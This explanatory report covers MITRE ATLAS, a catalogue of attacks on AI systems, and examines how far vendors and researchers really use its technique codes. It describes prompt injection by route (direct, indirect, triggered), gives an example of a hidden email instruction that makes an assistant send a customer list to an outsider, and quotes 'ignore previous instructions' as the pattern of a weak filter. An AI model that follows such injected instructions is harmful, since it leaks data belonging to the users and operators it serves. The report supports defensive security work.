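# How widely MITRE ATLAS is used by security vendors, red teams, governments and researchers

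## What is MITRE ATLAS, and what does one of its identifiers tell you?

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains it and publishes it as a website and a machine-readable data file. Each entry has a fixed code. For example, AML.T0051 is the code for prompt injection, which means slipping a language model instructions that its operator never meant it to follow.

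These codes appear in security products, accounts of real incidents, government documents, academic papers and the reports of red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. You have to know what a code contains before you can judge whether its appearance means a lot or very little.

### How the catalogue is built

ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacker behaviour against ordinary computer systems. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "a common language for threat-informed defense", meaning defence based on what attackers do. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, set the same aim for AI security, which they think needs the "shared language" that older fields of security already have.

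Both catalogues start with tactics. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting in or getting stolen data out. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a narrower variant of a technique. ATLAS also has mitigations, which are defensive measures, and case studies, which describe an attack step by step and link the steps to techniques. Technique pages on the website show examples from those steps. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) introduced this feature. The prefix of a code shows the kind of entry: AML.TA for a tactic, AML.T for a technique, AML.M for a mitigation and AML.CS for a case study. Three extra digits after a full stop mark a sub-technique.

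An attacker might hide an instruction in an email, knowing that the victim's AI assistant reads the inbox, and cause the assistant to email a customer list to an outside address. The hidden instruction is an example of AML.T0051. The outgoing email is an example of AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, and its goal is the tactic Exfiltration, AML.TA0010.

ATLAS borrows more heavily from ATT&CK for its tactics than for its techniques. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the official data file in its July 2026 version, has 16 tactics, and 14 of them link to a tactic in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers every way of reaching a model, from a public interface to a full copy, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack by training a stand-in model, poisoning the target or crafting inputs. Only 28 of the 101 techniques have a link to ATT&CK. Some of the unlinked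 techniques are still ordinary hacking. For example, the description of Reverse Shell (AML.T0072) does not mention AI.

ATLAS borrows its structure from ATT&CK, so it needs updating when ATT&CK changes. MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), but the July ATLAS file still has a single Defense Evasion tactic. Two ATLAS techniques, Exploitation for Credential Access and Exploitation for Defense Evasion, also link to the same ATT&CK code, T1211, so at least one of those links looks like a mistake.

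### AML.T0051, field by field

The record for prompt injection in the July file is short enough to show in full, apart from a few fields that only software uses.

| Field | Content for AML.T0051 |
|---|---|
| Name | LLM Prompt Injection |
| Description | Malicious prompts that make a large language model (LLM) act in unintended ways, often by dropping its original instructions for the attacker's |
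| Tactic | No such field in the record |
| Sub-techniques | AML.T0051.000 Direct; AML.T0051.001 Indirect; AML.T0051.002 Triggered |
| Maturity | Realized |
| Platforms | Generative AI; Agentic AI |
| Dates | Created 25 October 2023; modified 27 May 2026 |
| Link to ATT&CK | None |

The tactic row is empty because the file stores the links between techniques and tactics separately from the technique records, although the ATLAS website shows techniques in columns under their tactics. According to its description, AML.T0051 can serve more than one goal. An injected prompt can give the attacker a first way in, get past the model's defences, or let the attacker issue privileged commands. For the neighbouring entry, LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), MITRE explicitly names three tactics that a jailbreak can serve. Readers therefore can't tell from AML.T0051 alone what the attacker wanted at that point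 in an attack, so a report's author who knows the tactic should write it next to the identifier.

The sub-techniques divide the attack by its route. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the prompt. In an indirect injection, the model reads the prompt from another source, such as a web page or a database, while doing its normal work. A triggered injection stays inactive until a user does something or an event occurs in the victim's system, which is why MITRE ties it to agents (AI systems that can act through tools).

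A technique's platforms are the kinds of system it applies to. The file's four platform labels are Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI and Enterprise, which covers ordinary company systems. AML.T0051 lacks the Predictive AI label because systems such as image classifiers take no written instructions. The closest equivalent for an image classifier is Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043), which means altering an input until the model misclassifies it. That technique's only platform is Predictive AI.

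The creation date marks when ATLAS began covering language models. The records for jailbreaks, data leakage and the extraction of system prompts (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) have the same creation date. ExecutiveBiz reported that MITRE and Microsoft had updated the catalogue to include generative AI, partly because of incidents such as a privacy leak through a ChatGPT plugin. The modification date is less informative because most records in the file share it, which suggests a change of format rather than a revision specific to prompt injection.

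This file doesn't link prompt injection to an ATT&CK technique, so a security team that sorts its alerts by ATT&CK codes gets no equivalent from it. That is the best argument for a second catalogue, but the argument may weaken over time, since MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October include new AI-focused techniques in ATT&CK.

### What the code adds to the words

A bank's security analyst and an engineer at a software supplier may both say "prompt injection" but mean different attacks. One may mean a customer who talks a chatbot out of its rules, and the other white text on a web page that hijacks a browsing agent. These attacks need largely different defences, and the two might not notice the misunderstanding for some time. If the analyst writes AML.T0051.001, the engineer can look up the ATLAS definition and see that the prompt came in through a separate data channel.

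ATLAS also includes rules for telling similar techniques apart, which a glossary would not. For example, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) applies if the attacker tampers with a data source that an agent's tool draws on. If the content got there through the victim's own public-facing application, AML.T0093 may apply as well. If the content is a page on the attacker's own website, the technique may be Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078). If the tool itself is malicious and falsifies its answer, the code is AML.T0110.002. In everyday speech, all of these are called prompt injection. Two analysts who apply the rules carefully have a fair chance of giving the same incident the same codes, though the word "may" in two of the rules leaves them room to differ.

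A program can find, count and filter by the string AML.T0051 across thousands of alerts in any language. A search for "prompt injection" would miss alerts that say "instruction hijacking" and return news stories on the subject. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, the data also comes in STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging threat information between security tools. An identifier can stay the same even when the name changes, as with AML.T0053, which was once LLM Plugin Compromise and is now AI Agent Tool Invocation.

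The code has no field for severity, whether the attack worked, the model attacked or the wording of the prompt. It also has no redundancy, so a wrong digit can turn it into the code for a different attack. MITRE made this mistake in its July file, where the entry on the use of stolen session cookies refers the reader to Steal Web Session Cookie under AML.T0103. That is the code for Deploy AI Agent, and the correct one is AML.T0113. Writing the attack's name beside its code is an easy way to guard against such errors.

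### Growth since 2020

ATLAS began in the autumn of 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, released jointly by MITRE, Microsoft and a group of companies and universities. According to Eidson, in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, it was renamed with version 2.0 in 2021 because the people behind it wanted a stronger name to attract more users. The early counts below come from MITRE's *June 2021* (2021) and *Updates* (2025). The November 2025 figure comes from Vectra AI, the May 2026 figure from a capture of that month's data file (MITRE, 2026), and the July 2026 figures from a count of the records in the file.

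| Date | Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2020 | Adversarial ML Threat Matrix | – | – | – |
| June 2021 | ATLAS launch, data v2.0.0 | 16 | 30 | 17 |
| September 2025 | Data v5.0.0 | 15 | 66 | 46 |
| November 2025 | Data v5.1.0 | 16 | 84 (reported) | – |
| May 2026 | 2026.05 | 16 | 101 | – |
| July 2026 | 2026.07 | 16 | 101 | 77 |

Part of the jump from 66 to 84 techniques in two months is probably due to record-keeping. In the July 2026 file, 73 techniques have creation dates of 30 September 2025 or earlier, seven more than the total in MITRE's release notes for that month. Another nine have dates between 27 October and 5 November, bringing the count to 82. That is close to the vendor's 84, so the official 66 is the figure that doesn't fit. MITRE may not have updated the total in the release notes, or some records may have creation dates earlier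 than their publication.

The flat line from May to July understates how much changed. Three techniques in the July file date from June and July, so if both totals are right, three older ones are no longer listed as techniques. One of these is Publish Poisoned Datasets, which the July file replaces with a sub-technique of a new entry, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115). Because techniques can be removed, the highest number in use doesn't show how many there are. The codes run from AML.T0000 to AML.T0115, which would make 116 techniques, but 15 of those numbers are vacant.

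Much of the recent growth in ATLAS concerns AI agents. The September 2025 release added techniques for poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and using its tools to exfiltrate data. According to Cunningham and Dotter, a project that MITRE and member companies began in 2024 added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

ATLAS is still much smaller than ATT&CK. Version 20 of ATT&CK, released in October 2026, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its Enterprise section, which covers company networks. ATLAS has a bit under half as many techniques and about a sixth as many sub-techniques. It averages fewer than one sub-technique per technique, compared with about two in ATT&CK, so a defender using ATLAS will more often have to record an attack under a general technique because the specific variant has no code of its own.

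ATLAS changes faster than ATT&CK, though. MITRE released ATT&CK versions in April and October 2026, and the Enterprise part gained five techniques between them. ATLAS used to come out irregularly, with 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025 and one gap of seven months. Cunningham and Dotter report that the team switched to monthly releases in 2026. Dates such as 2026.07 have replaced version numbers such as v5.4.0. The file has 33 techniques and sub-techniques with creation dates in 2026, in batches at the end of January, March, June and July and one in late April.

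New attacks get an identifier sooner this way, but a product table or training course goes out of date within weeks. A claim to cover "all of ATLAS" also means little unless it specifies the release.

### Three grades of evidence

Since September 2025 each technique has also had a maturity grade, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind its use. Feasible means the technique has been shown to work in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. Realized means a threat actor has used it in a real incident. One incident is enough for Realized, so the grade doesn't measure how common or damaging an attack is.

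Of the 101 techniques in the July file, 45 are Realized, 51 Demonstrated and 5 Feasible. ATLAS therefore records no real attacker yet for more than half of its techniques, whereas MITRE describes ATT&CK, the model for ATLAS, as grounded in real-world observation. Including these techniques is reasonable in a young field, because defenders need to prepare before attacks occur, but it means that an ATLAS code in a document does not prove that anyone has used the technique in a real attack. Users can filter techniques by maturity on the website to separate those with recorded real attacks from the rest.

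ATLAS also grades sub-techniques, and their grades can differ from the parent technique's. AML.T0051 and its direct form are graded Realized, but its indirect and triggered forms are only Demonstrated. Someone who cites "AML.T0051, Realized" as the reason to defend a browsing agent against indirect injection is therefore citing evidence for the direct form.

The grades also need checking before anyone bases a decision on them. MITRE rates Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) as Feasible but gives a higher grade, Demonstrated, to AML.T0069.002, a sub-technique that describes almost the same thing. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001) is also Feasible, although its description lists several real frauds, including a fake video call that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The definition of Realized asks for an attack on an AI-enabled system, and these fraudsters deceived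 people, but that doesn't seem to explain the lower grade. Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102) is Realized, and the example in its description is malware by the hacking group APT28 that used a language model as a tool. More likely, the grades follow the case studies MITRE has attached to each entry and haven't been updated to match the descriptions. A security team that sets its priorities by filtering for Realized entries will therefore miss deepfake phishing.

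## What would show that ATLAS is a working vocabulary and not just a citation?

An author may include a code like AML.T0051 in a document because a template has a column for ATLAS, and nobody may ever read that column. A security team may also receive the same code from a supplier and change its defences in response. Counting appearances treats these two cases alike, so measuring how widely people use ATLAS requires looking at what they do with each code.

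### Four levels of use

| Level | What it looks like | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | A text names ATLAS but no technique identifier | A search of the text finds "ATLAS" but not "AML.T" |
| Mapping | A text or table sets its own categories beside ATLAS identifiers | A reader can look up one of the document's categories and find a technique code next to it |
| Structured field | Software stores the identifier as data | A user can filter the records by AML.T0051 and get a count |
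| Exchange | One organisation acts on an identifier that another, independent one assigned | The recipient would have acted differently if the sender had written a different code |

ATLAS would be working as a vocabulary if a code sent by one organization changed what another did. For example, a software supplier might tell a hospital that attackers hijacked its chatbot using AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection. The hospital's security team then searches its detection rules (the conditions that make security software raise an alert) for that code, finds no match, and writes a rule for it. If the supplier had written AML.T0051.000, direct injection, the team would have looked at what users type into the chatbot instead of the documents the chatbot reads.

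Only structured fields and exchanges show that ATLAS is a working vocabulary, because mistakes there have consequences that give people a reason to learn the definitions. A wrong code in a structured field puts an alert in the wrong category, and in an exchange it sends somebody to fix the wrong thing. Mistakes in mentions and mappings usually have little or no effect. A mapping table with a wrong code still reads well, so the mistake can survive for years.

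A published mapping doesn't show that anyone uses ATLAS to communicate, but mappings are still useful. A company that sorts its risks by its own scheme can use one to find the relevant ATLAS entries, and people probably need such tables before they can start exchanging codes.

Structured fields have a weakness too, since a vendor can fill in a field that no customer filters by. They show that the software supports the vocabulary, but a log of customers' searches would show whether anyone uses it. Exchange between organisations is better evidence but much harder to observe, because you need to know what happened inside both.

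### Coverage, and how it can be empty

Vendors like to express their use of a catalogue as a percentage. For ATLAS, the calculation is:

**coverage = distinct ATLAS techniques named ÷ techniques in the ATLAS release used**

"Distinct" means that a product with forty rules for AML.T0051 gets credit for one technique. Codes no longer in the release don't count. Sub-techniques need a separate calculation, because a product that detects only direct prompt injection would otherwise get full credit for AML.T0051.

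In this example, every number is invented except MITRE's total of 101 techniques for July 2026. A monitoring product's data sheet lists 84 technique codes, three of which MITRE has withdrawn, so the product's listed coverage is 81 of the 101 techniques, or 80%. The product has detection rules for only 40 of them, which reduces coverage to 40%. The other 41 are listed because the marketing department thinks the product "helps with" them. The vendor ships most of the rules switched off because they raise too many false alarms, so customers who never change the settings have working rules for 15 techniques, or 15%. The rule for one of those techniques, prompt injection, searches for the English words "ignore previous instructions", so an attacker who writes in French gets past it.

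The vendor could truthfully report its "ATLAS coverage" as 80%, 40% or 15%. A program that only stored a copy of MITRE's data file would score 100%.

Coverage percentages also change when the number of techniques in ATLAS changes. Suppose another product named 60 techniques in September 2025, when MITRE's official total was 66, for a coverage of 91%. If all 60 are still in the July 2026 release, its coverage is now 59%, even though the product hasn't changed.

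### How researchers have measured the use of ATT&CK

ATT&CK is older than ATLAS, and researchers have tested several ways of measuring its use. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined detection rules. They took a snapshot in October 2022 of the rules in three commercial security products (Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic) and in Sigma, a public collection to which anyone can contribute. They then counted how many of the 191 techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK had at least one rule.

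| Rule set | Rules with ATT&CK tags | Distinct techniques | Coverage | Coverage by high-risk rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | No risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | Not comparable |

The last column uses the vendors' own risk scores. About half of the coverage in Splunk and Elastic comes from rules that may get little attention, because analysts are likely to look at high-risk alerts first. Carbon Black scores the severity of an attack instead of its risk, and its coverage drops much less, from 55% to 46%. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on how each vendor scores its rules.

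There were also 53 techniques that none of the three products covered. Three of the researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques and found likely reasons for 51 of the gaps. For 21, the known detection methods don't work well, and MITRE itself warns of this for 14 of them. Another 13 target systems other than the endpoints (the laptops and servers that the products monitor). Eight happen on other people's platforms, such as when an attacker reads a company's social media. A vendor could still raise its coverage by writing rules for some of these techniques, but its customers would mostly get false alarms.

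The study's most important finding for a shared vocabulary is how often products labeled the same threat differently. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as specific malware or hacking groups, that at least two products named in their rules. For 19 of them, no two products shared even one technique label, and the products agreed fully on only one threat. Some of this is reasonable, since a hacking group does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. But the researchers also found nearly identical rules with different labels. Elastic and Splunk each had a rule for suspicious use of nslookup, a standard Windows tool for looking up internet addresses. Elastic put the activity under Command and Control, meaning communication with machines the attacker has taken over, while Splunk put it under Exfiltration, the theft of data. An analyst could reach a different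 conclusion about the attacker's aim depending on which product the company had bought.

All four rule sets pass the test for a structured field, and customers can search them by technique. But a Splunk customer and an Elastic customer could still misunderstand each other because the labels vary. A MITRE employee suggested to the researchers that this variation might even be a good thing, and the researchers agreed that experienced analysts can cope with it. That seems right for an analyst who reads the full alert, but it is less convincing for a program that sees only the code, which is the kind of use codes are supposed to be good for.

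A rule in a vendor's collection isn't necessarily running at a customer's site. CardinalOps, a security vendor, looked at hundreds of live monitoring systems with more than 13,000 unique rules. According to BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025), the systems missed 79% of the ATT&CK techniques that attackers use, although their logs held enough data to detect over 90%. On average, 13% of the rules could never fire because of faults such as missing log fields. CardinalOps has a commercial interest in finding gaps, and its sample differs from Virkud's, so the difference between 21% and roughly 50% doesn't measure how many rules customers leave unused. The broken rules are the more useful finding, because each carries a tag and would count towards coverage in any study based only on reading the rules.

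MITRE has since tried to measure how much detection a tag represents. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) divides each technique into "implementations", the different ways of carrying it out. For instance, an attacker can schedule a malicious program on Windows through PowerShell, the command line, a task file or direct edits to the registry. If a company's rules detect two of a technique's eight known implementations, implementation coverage is 2/8, whereas a conventional chart would colour the technique green.

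Feffer adds two scores for the quality of each rule. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the signal. A rule that matches one file name scores low because attackers can rename files. Precision is how well the signal separates attacks from normal activity. A free calculator works out all three measures from rules in Sigma's format. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does research with member companies, tried the approach on 144 Sigma rules that use Windows security logs. It concluded that ATT&CK labels alone don't reveal the depth or quality of detection. In a follow-up on Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, it found that high technique coverage can hide gaps in all three measures. These conclusions deserve some extra weight because MITRE owns ATT&CK and would benefit from a flattering result.

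The number of academic papers about a catalogue shows that researchers find it interesting, but doesn't show whether they need it. *SoK* (Roy and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic review of research on ATT&CK, and it called for more work on practical use. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Al-Sada and colleagues, 2023) covered more than fifty papers, and *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) covered 417. Some of this research depends heavily on the technique codes. One team in Al-Sada's review ran samples of 951 families of Windows malware through an automated analysis service and plotted their behaviour on ATT&CK, which would be impossible without technique labels. To learn whether researchers need the catalogue, a reviewer has to read each paper and check what would be left without the codes.

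Surveys can reach people who publish nothing. Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of security professionals in which 57% of respondents used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked. But staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that customers often took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". Some of the use that a survey records may therefore be based on a misunderstanding of ATT&CK.

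### Exchange is the hardest level to measure

ATT&CK does have arrangements that make exchange possible. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a warning about Volt Typhoon from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other agencies, has tables that match the group's activity to ATT&CK techniques. It states that the tables follow version 14 and refers readers to a guide on choosing codes. A recipient can load the codes into its own software without guessing which version they come from. However, the warning shows only that the codes were sent. Proving that a recipient used them would require its record of a search or a new rule that followed from a particular code.

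The Center for Threat-Informed Defense comes closer with its Sightings Ecosystem, in which organisations anonymously pool their detections of ATT&CK techniques. The project is meant to show which techniques a typical organisation needs to defend against. If a bank moves a technique up its list of defensive priorities because other companies keep reporting it, the bank has acted on their labels. The number of organisations that change their plans because of the results would be a better measure of exchange than the number that send in data, though the second is easy to count.

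### Which of these methods would work for ATLAS?

The count of tagged rules would be the easiest measure to carry over from ATT&CK to ATLAS. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) lists how many rules each of four collections has for every ATT&CK technique. A short script could do the same for ATLAS technique codes, which begin with AML.T, as long as the rules have been tagged with them. Virkud's team ignored sub-techniques because the vendors rarely used them. That would be a mistake for ATLAS, because direct and indirect prompt injection require very different defences.

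An ATLAS version would also need to deal with techniques that no defender can see. An attacker who trains a stand-in model on a private computer leaves nothing in the victim's logs. A fair study would report coverage of the whole catalogue and, separately, of the techniques a monitoring product could reasonably detect. Somebody would have to decide which techniques belong in the second group, and vendors would have an incentive to keep it small.

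Comparing the labels that different organisations give to the same threat needs no change, only AI incidents or attacks that at least two organisations have labelled independently. Even twenty such cases would be informative, since Virkud's main result on labels rests on 37.

Implementation coverage would take more work to measure. Feffer's team built its list of implementations from ATT&CK's many examples and from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack tests, and scored signals from Windows logs. These logs record events such as a program starting, but they don't normally contain the web page that hijacked an AI agent. The method would therefore need logs of prompts and tool calls, as well as a library of AI attacks, some of which could come from ATLAS case studies. Implementation coverage suits prompt injection well, because that one technique covers so many ways of wording and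 hiding an instruction that a single tag gives almost no information.

Counting which ATLAS techniques appear in incident reports would be an easy test. Cyentia Institute's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* found that 36% of ATT&CK techniques appeared in none of its 22 industry sources. The same exercise for ATLAS would show which entries people outside MITRE ever need. The results would be hard to interpret at first, since a technique may be missing from reports only because few organisations yet monitor their AI systems.

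All of these studies measured ATT&CK, so none of their percentages apply to ATLAS. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated one of the studies with ATLAS identifiers.

### What practitioners say about ATLAS

A search found no practitioner survey that asks about ATLAS by name, so there is no sound figure for the share of security teams that use it. Anyone who quotes one should give the sample, the sponsor and the exact question. Such a survey would be feasible, since the SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, had 536 respondents for its latest survey on AI. That survey covered adoption, governance and the use of AI for attacks, so it doesn't show how many respondents work with ATLAS.

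It would be more useful for a survey to ask whether respondents have recorded an ATLAS technique code in an alert, a rule or a report in the past three months than to ask "Do you use MITRE ATLAS?", because someone who had only opened the website once would say yes to the second question. A follow-up could ask whether another organisation has sent them such a code and what they did with it. The answers would distinguish respondents who record or exchange codes from those who merely approve of ATLAS, and the follow-up would provide the first real estimate of how much organisations exchange them.

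The clearest public statement of interest is from Thoughtworks, a software consultancy whose twice-yearly *Technology Radar* sorts technologies into four rings called Adopt, Trial, Assess and Caution. In April 2026, Thoughtworks put ATLAS in Assess, which is for things to "look at closely, but not necessarily trial yet", unless they suit the reader particularly well. Thoughtworks reports that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. It recommends ATLAS as an aid to threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system.

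This opinion is favourable, for the same reason MITRE gives for having a catalogue, but it is weak evidence of use. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, describes the guide's 118 entries as things that Thoughtworks has used or that otherwise caught its eye, so a place in the guide doesn't prove that its consultants work with ATLAS. The entry also names no technique identifier, so it counts only as a mention. A move to Trial would be stronger evidence, since Thoughtworks reserves that ring for things it considers ready for use.

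### How a count of adopters goes wrong

Web pages are the easiest thing to count but the least informative, because one announcement can appear on dozens of news sites. A search for "ATLAS" also returns unrelated results, such as the particle physics experiment of the same name. Searching for "AML.T", the prefix of ATLAS technique identifiers, removes most of these but still finds every stored copy of MITRE's data file, which contains all the identifiers. It makes more sense to count organisations that do something with the identifiers, counting each one once at the highest level it reaches.

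Lists of adopters usually lack a denominator. Virkud and colleagues found at least 19 security vendors that had used ATT&CK in their advertising, but nobody knows how many they could have found, so we can't tell whether most vendors do this or only a few. Their figures for detection rules are much more useful because they are based on complete rule sets. For ATLAS, ten products carrying the identifiers would be most of a market of twelve AI security products but a small share of a market of three hundred.

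A lot of real use is private. A bank may tag every AI-related alert with an ATLAS code and never say so publicly, and most companies have good reasons not to publish their incidents. Even detection rules can be hard to obtain. Splunk and Elastic publish theirs, but Virkud's team needed a licence and the vendor's permission to study Carbon Black's. A public count therefore gives only a minimum, and without a survey we can't tell how much higher the true figure is. A lack of public examples is also weaker evidence that ATLAS isn't used than it seems.

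Contributors to ATLAS inflate the count of adopters. For the latest phase of its work on ATLAS, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense thanked 16 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, JPMorganChase, Siemens and Verizon Business. Several of them sell security products. When one of these companies puts ATLAS codes in a product or a report, the use is real and its customers may benefit. But the company helped write the catalogue, already knew the definitions and has an interest in its success, so its use is weak evidence that an outsider would adopt ATLAS. These companies also tend to be large and publish a lot, so they make up an outsized share of any list of adopters. Counting them separately avoids the problem. Thoughtworks is not among the 16, so its few sentences are better evidence that ATLAS has spread than a long report from Microsoft would be.

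## Which security products carry ATLAS identifiers, and what do they do with them?

The best-documented case is Elastic, whose software collects an organisation's logs and raises alerts from them. Some of its detection rules carry ATLAS identifiers, and customers can search and count the rules by identifier, as Elastic's *MITRE coverage* explains. Many other security vendors have a web page about ATLAS, which is a much smaller commitment because a marketing team can write one without changing the product.

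### Explainer pages and products

CrowdStrike's *Introduction to MITRE ATLAS*, a typical explainer, describes ATLAS as a standardised vocabulary for attacks on AI and compares it with ATT&CK. Such pages also bring in people who search for the term.

Some explainers also quote ATLAS codes. Vectra AI uses AML.T0051 to show what a sub-technique is. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI models, uses AML.T0040 as its example of a technique and AML.CS0003, an attack on Cylance's malware detector, as its example of a case study. These pages don't match the codes to the vendor's own alerts, so they are closer to mentions of ATLAS than to mappings. HiddenLayer also uses an outdated name for AML.T0040, "ML Model Inference API Access", in which MITRE has since changed "ML" to "AI".

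A vendor that publishes an explainer on ATLAS may also include ATLAS identifiers in its product. An explainer isn't enough to establish whether it does, but a sample alert could be.

Expel monitors other companies' systems and investigates the alerts. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* reports that the company used to map most of its detections to ATT&CK, which left it with no framework for alerts about machine-learning behaviour. Expel now labels detections with ATLAS in Workbench, its alert-handling product. Customers receive these labels but may never need them, because they pay Expel to do the investigating. A customer would be using the labels if it saw a run of AML.T0051.001 (indirect prompt injection) alerts and stopped its AI assistant from reading outside email.

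Zenity, which sells protection for AI agents, has identifiers of its own. Zenity's *Rule Changelog* lists rules under codes such as ZN_P00236.

| Vendor | What the vendor has published | Level of use | Date or version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | Detection rules with ATLAS codes, and a chart that counts them | Structured field | Chart uses ATLAS 2026.09 |
| Expel | A statement that it labels detections with ATLAS | Structured field, on the company's word | Undated |
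| Zenity | A list of rules | Own codes | Undated |
| HiddenLayer | An explainer with example codes | Mention | Undated |
| Vectra AI | An explainer with example codes | Mention | Covers ATLAS v5.4.0 of February 2026 |
| CrowdStrike | An explainer | Mention | Undated |

The table covers only some vendors. Microsoft, Google, Palo Alto Networks and Splunk all sell products that could carry ATLAS identifiers, and their absence from the table is not evidence that those products lack them.

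### How a detection rule names a technique

Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025) is a rule that watches Macs for AI tools contacting unfamiliar internet addresses. Three conditions have to hold before it raises an alert:

- The program is on a list of AI tools and related software, such as Claude, Cursor and Ollama.
- The address is missing from a long list of ordinary destinations, such as GitHub and OpenAI.
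- The address is new, meaning that it hasn't come up in the previous seven days.

In the attack Elastic has in mind, someone hijacks an AI tool, perhaps through a hidden instruction or a malicious plug-in. The tool then contacts the attacker's server to fetch commands or send stolen data. The rule detects only that connection, not the hijacking, and Elastic warns that developers trying out new AI tools will also trigger it.

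The rule lists its ATLAS technique both in a tag, "Mitre Atlas: AML.T0072", and in a block of separate fields next to a similar block for ATT&CK. The tag is one of 14, and others cover things like the operating system and the expected noise.

| Field | ATLAS block | ATT&CK block |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the catalogue | 2026.08 | Not given |
| Tactic | Command and Control, AML.TA0014 | Command and Control, TA0011 |
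| Technique | Cyber Communication Channel, AML.T0072 | Application Layer Protocol, T1071 |
| Sub-technique | None | Web Protocols, T1071.001 |

The ATLAS block includes the tactic and the release, which a bare code lacks. The tactic shows an analyst what the attacker was presumably trying to achieve, and the release identifies which definition applied.

In MITRE's July file, AML.T0072 was named Reverse Shell, which means getting a victim's machine to open a command line for the attacker over an outgoing connection. Elastic, with the August release, calls it Cyber Communication Channel, so MITRE probably renamed and widened the technique in between. The wider name fits a rule about connections to unfamiliar addresses. Reverse Shell would have been wrong, because most such connections don't involve a command line.

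For this rule, though, the ATLAS code adds little to the ATT&CK code. Both put the connection under Command and Control, and the ATT&CK code is more specific because it also identifies the connection as web traffic. An analyst learns from the rule's title and description that AI is involved.

The analyst can also respond without the code by following Elastic's guide, which recommends checking the address's age and reputation, finding out what triggered the connection, and looking for recent changes to the AI tool's configuration. If the address is malicious, the guide recommends blocking it and replacing any keys that the tool had access to. The code is a label that lets people find and count the alert later.

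### Elastic changed its mind about the code

In December 2025 Elastic had tagged the same rule differently, as T0086 (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation) in ATLAS. The rule's ATT&CK entry already listed Command and Control as the tactic, so the two labels implied different aims for the attacker. Virkud and colleagues found the same disagreement over a rule for nslookup, but between Elastic and Splunk rather than within a single rule.

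The new label is safer, because a connection to an unfamiliar address doesn't prove that any data was exfiltrated. The structured block may have forced the correction, since it requires a tactic and AML.T0086 belongs under Exfiltration. Either way, the change is a small sign of real use, because people rarely correct codes that nobody reads. Elastic's correction is incomplete, since the rule's reference list still links to AML.T0086.

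Even Elastic's own page for the rule shows the ATLAS code only as a tag and lists only the ATT&CK entry in its section on frameworks. A reader could easily take the ATLAS code for an informal keyword.

Elastic also used to leave out the "AML." prefix. In April 2026, detection.fyi, a public index of detection rules, still showed another Elastic rule with the tag "Mitre Atlas: T0086". Searching for "AML.T", the obvious way to count uses of ATLAS, would have missed that rule, and a reader could have mistaken T0086 for an ATT&CK code, because those also begin with a T and four digits. Elastic's newer tags include the prefix, so a researcher comparing 2025 with 2026 would have to search for both forms to avoid counting the change in spelling as growth.

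### What customers can do with the codes

Elastic's software has a page that shows which techniques a customer's rules address. Up to version 9.5, the page covered only ATT&CK and had ATT&CK in its name, but it now has a second tab for ATLAS. Each tab shows a grid with a column for each tactic and a cell for each technique, and a cell gets darker as more rules address that technique. A rule with both ATT&CK and ATLAS identifiers counts on both tabs.

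By default, Elastic's coverage chart counts only the rules that the customer has enabled, not all those installed. This is a stricter measure than a list in a data sheet, but it doesn't show whether the rules work.

Customers can search the grid by a technique's name or code and see how many rules match, which meets the test for a structured field.

Elastic's customers can also give ATLAS codes to rules they write themselves. These choices would be better evidence of how far ATLAS has spread than anything Elastic does, because an engineer who picks a code for a new rule has to decide which ATLAS definition fits. Probably only Elastic could count the customers who have done this.

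The grid has some of the usual weaknesses of coverage charts. It shades each cell by the number of rules, so ten poor rules look better than one good one. Elastic also provides a button that enables every installed rule for a technique at once. This saves time, but it lets a customer darken the chart in a few clicks with rules that later cause false alarms.

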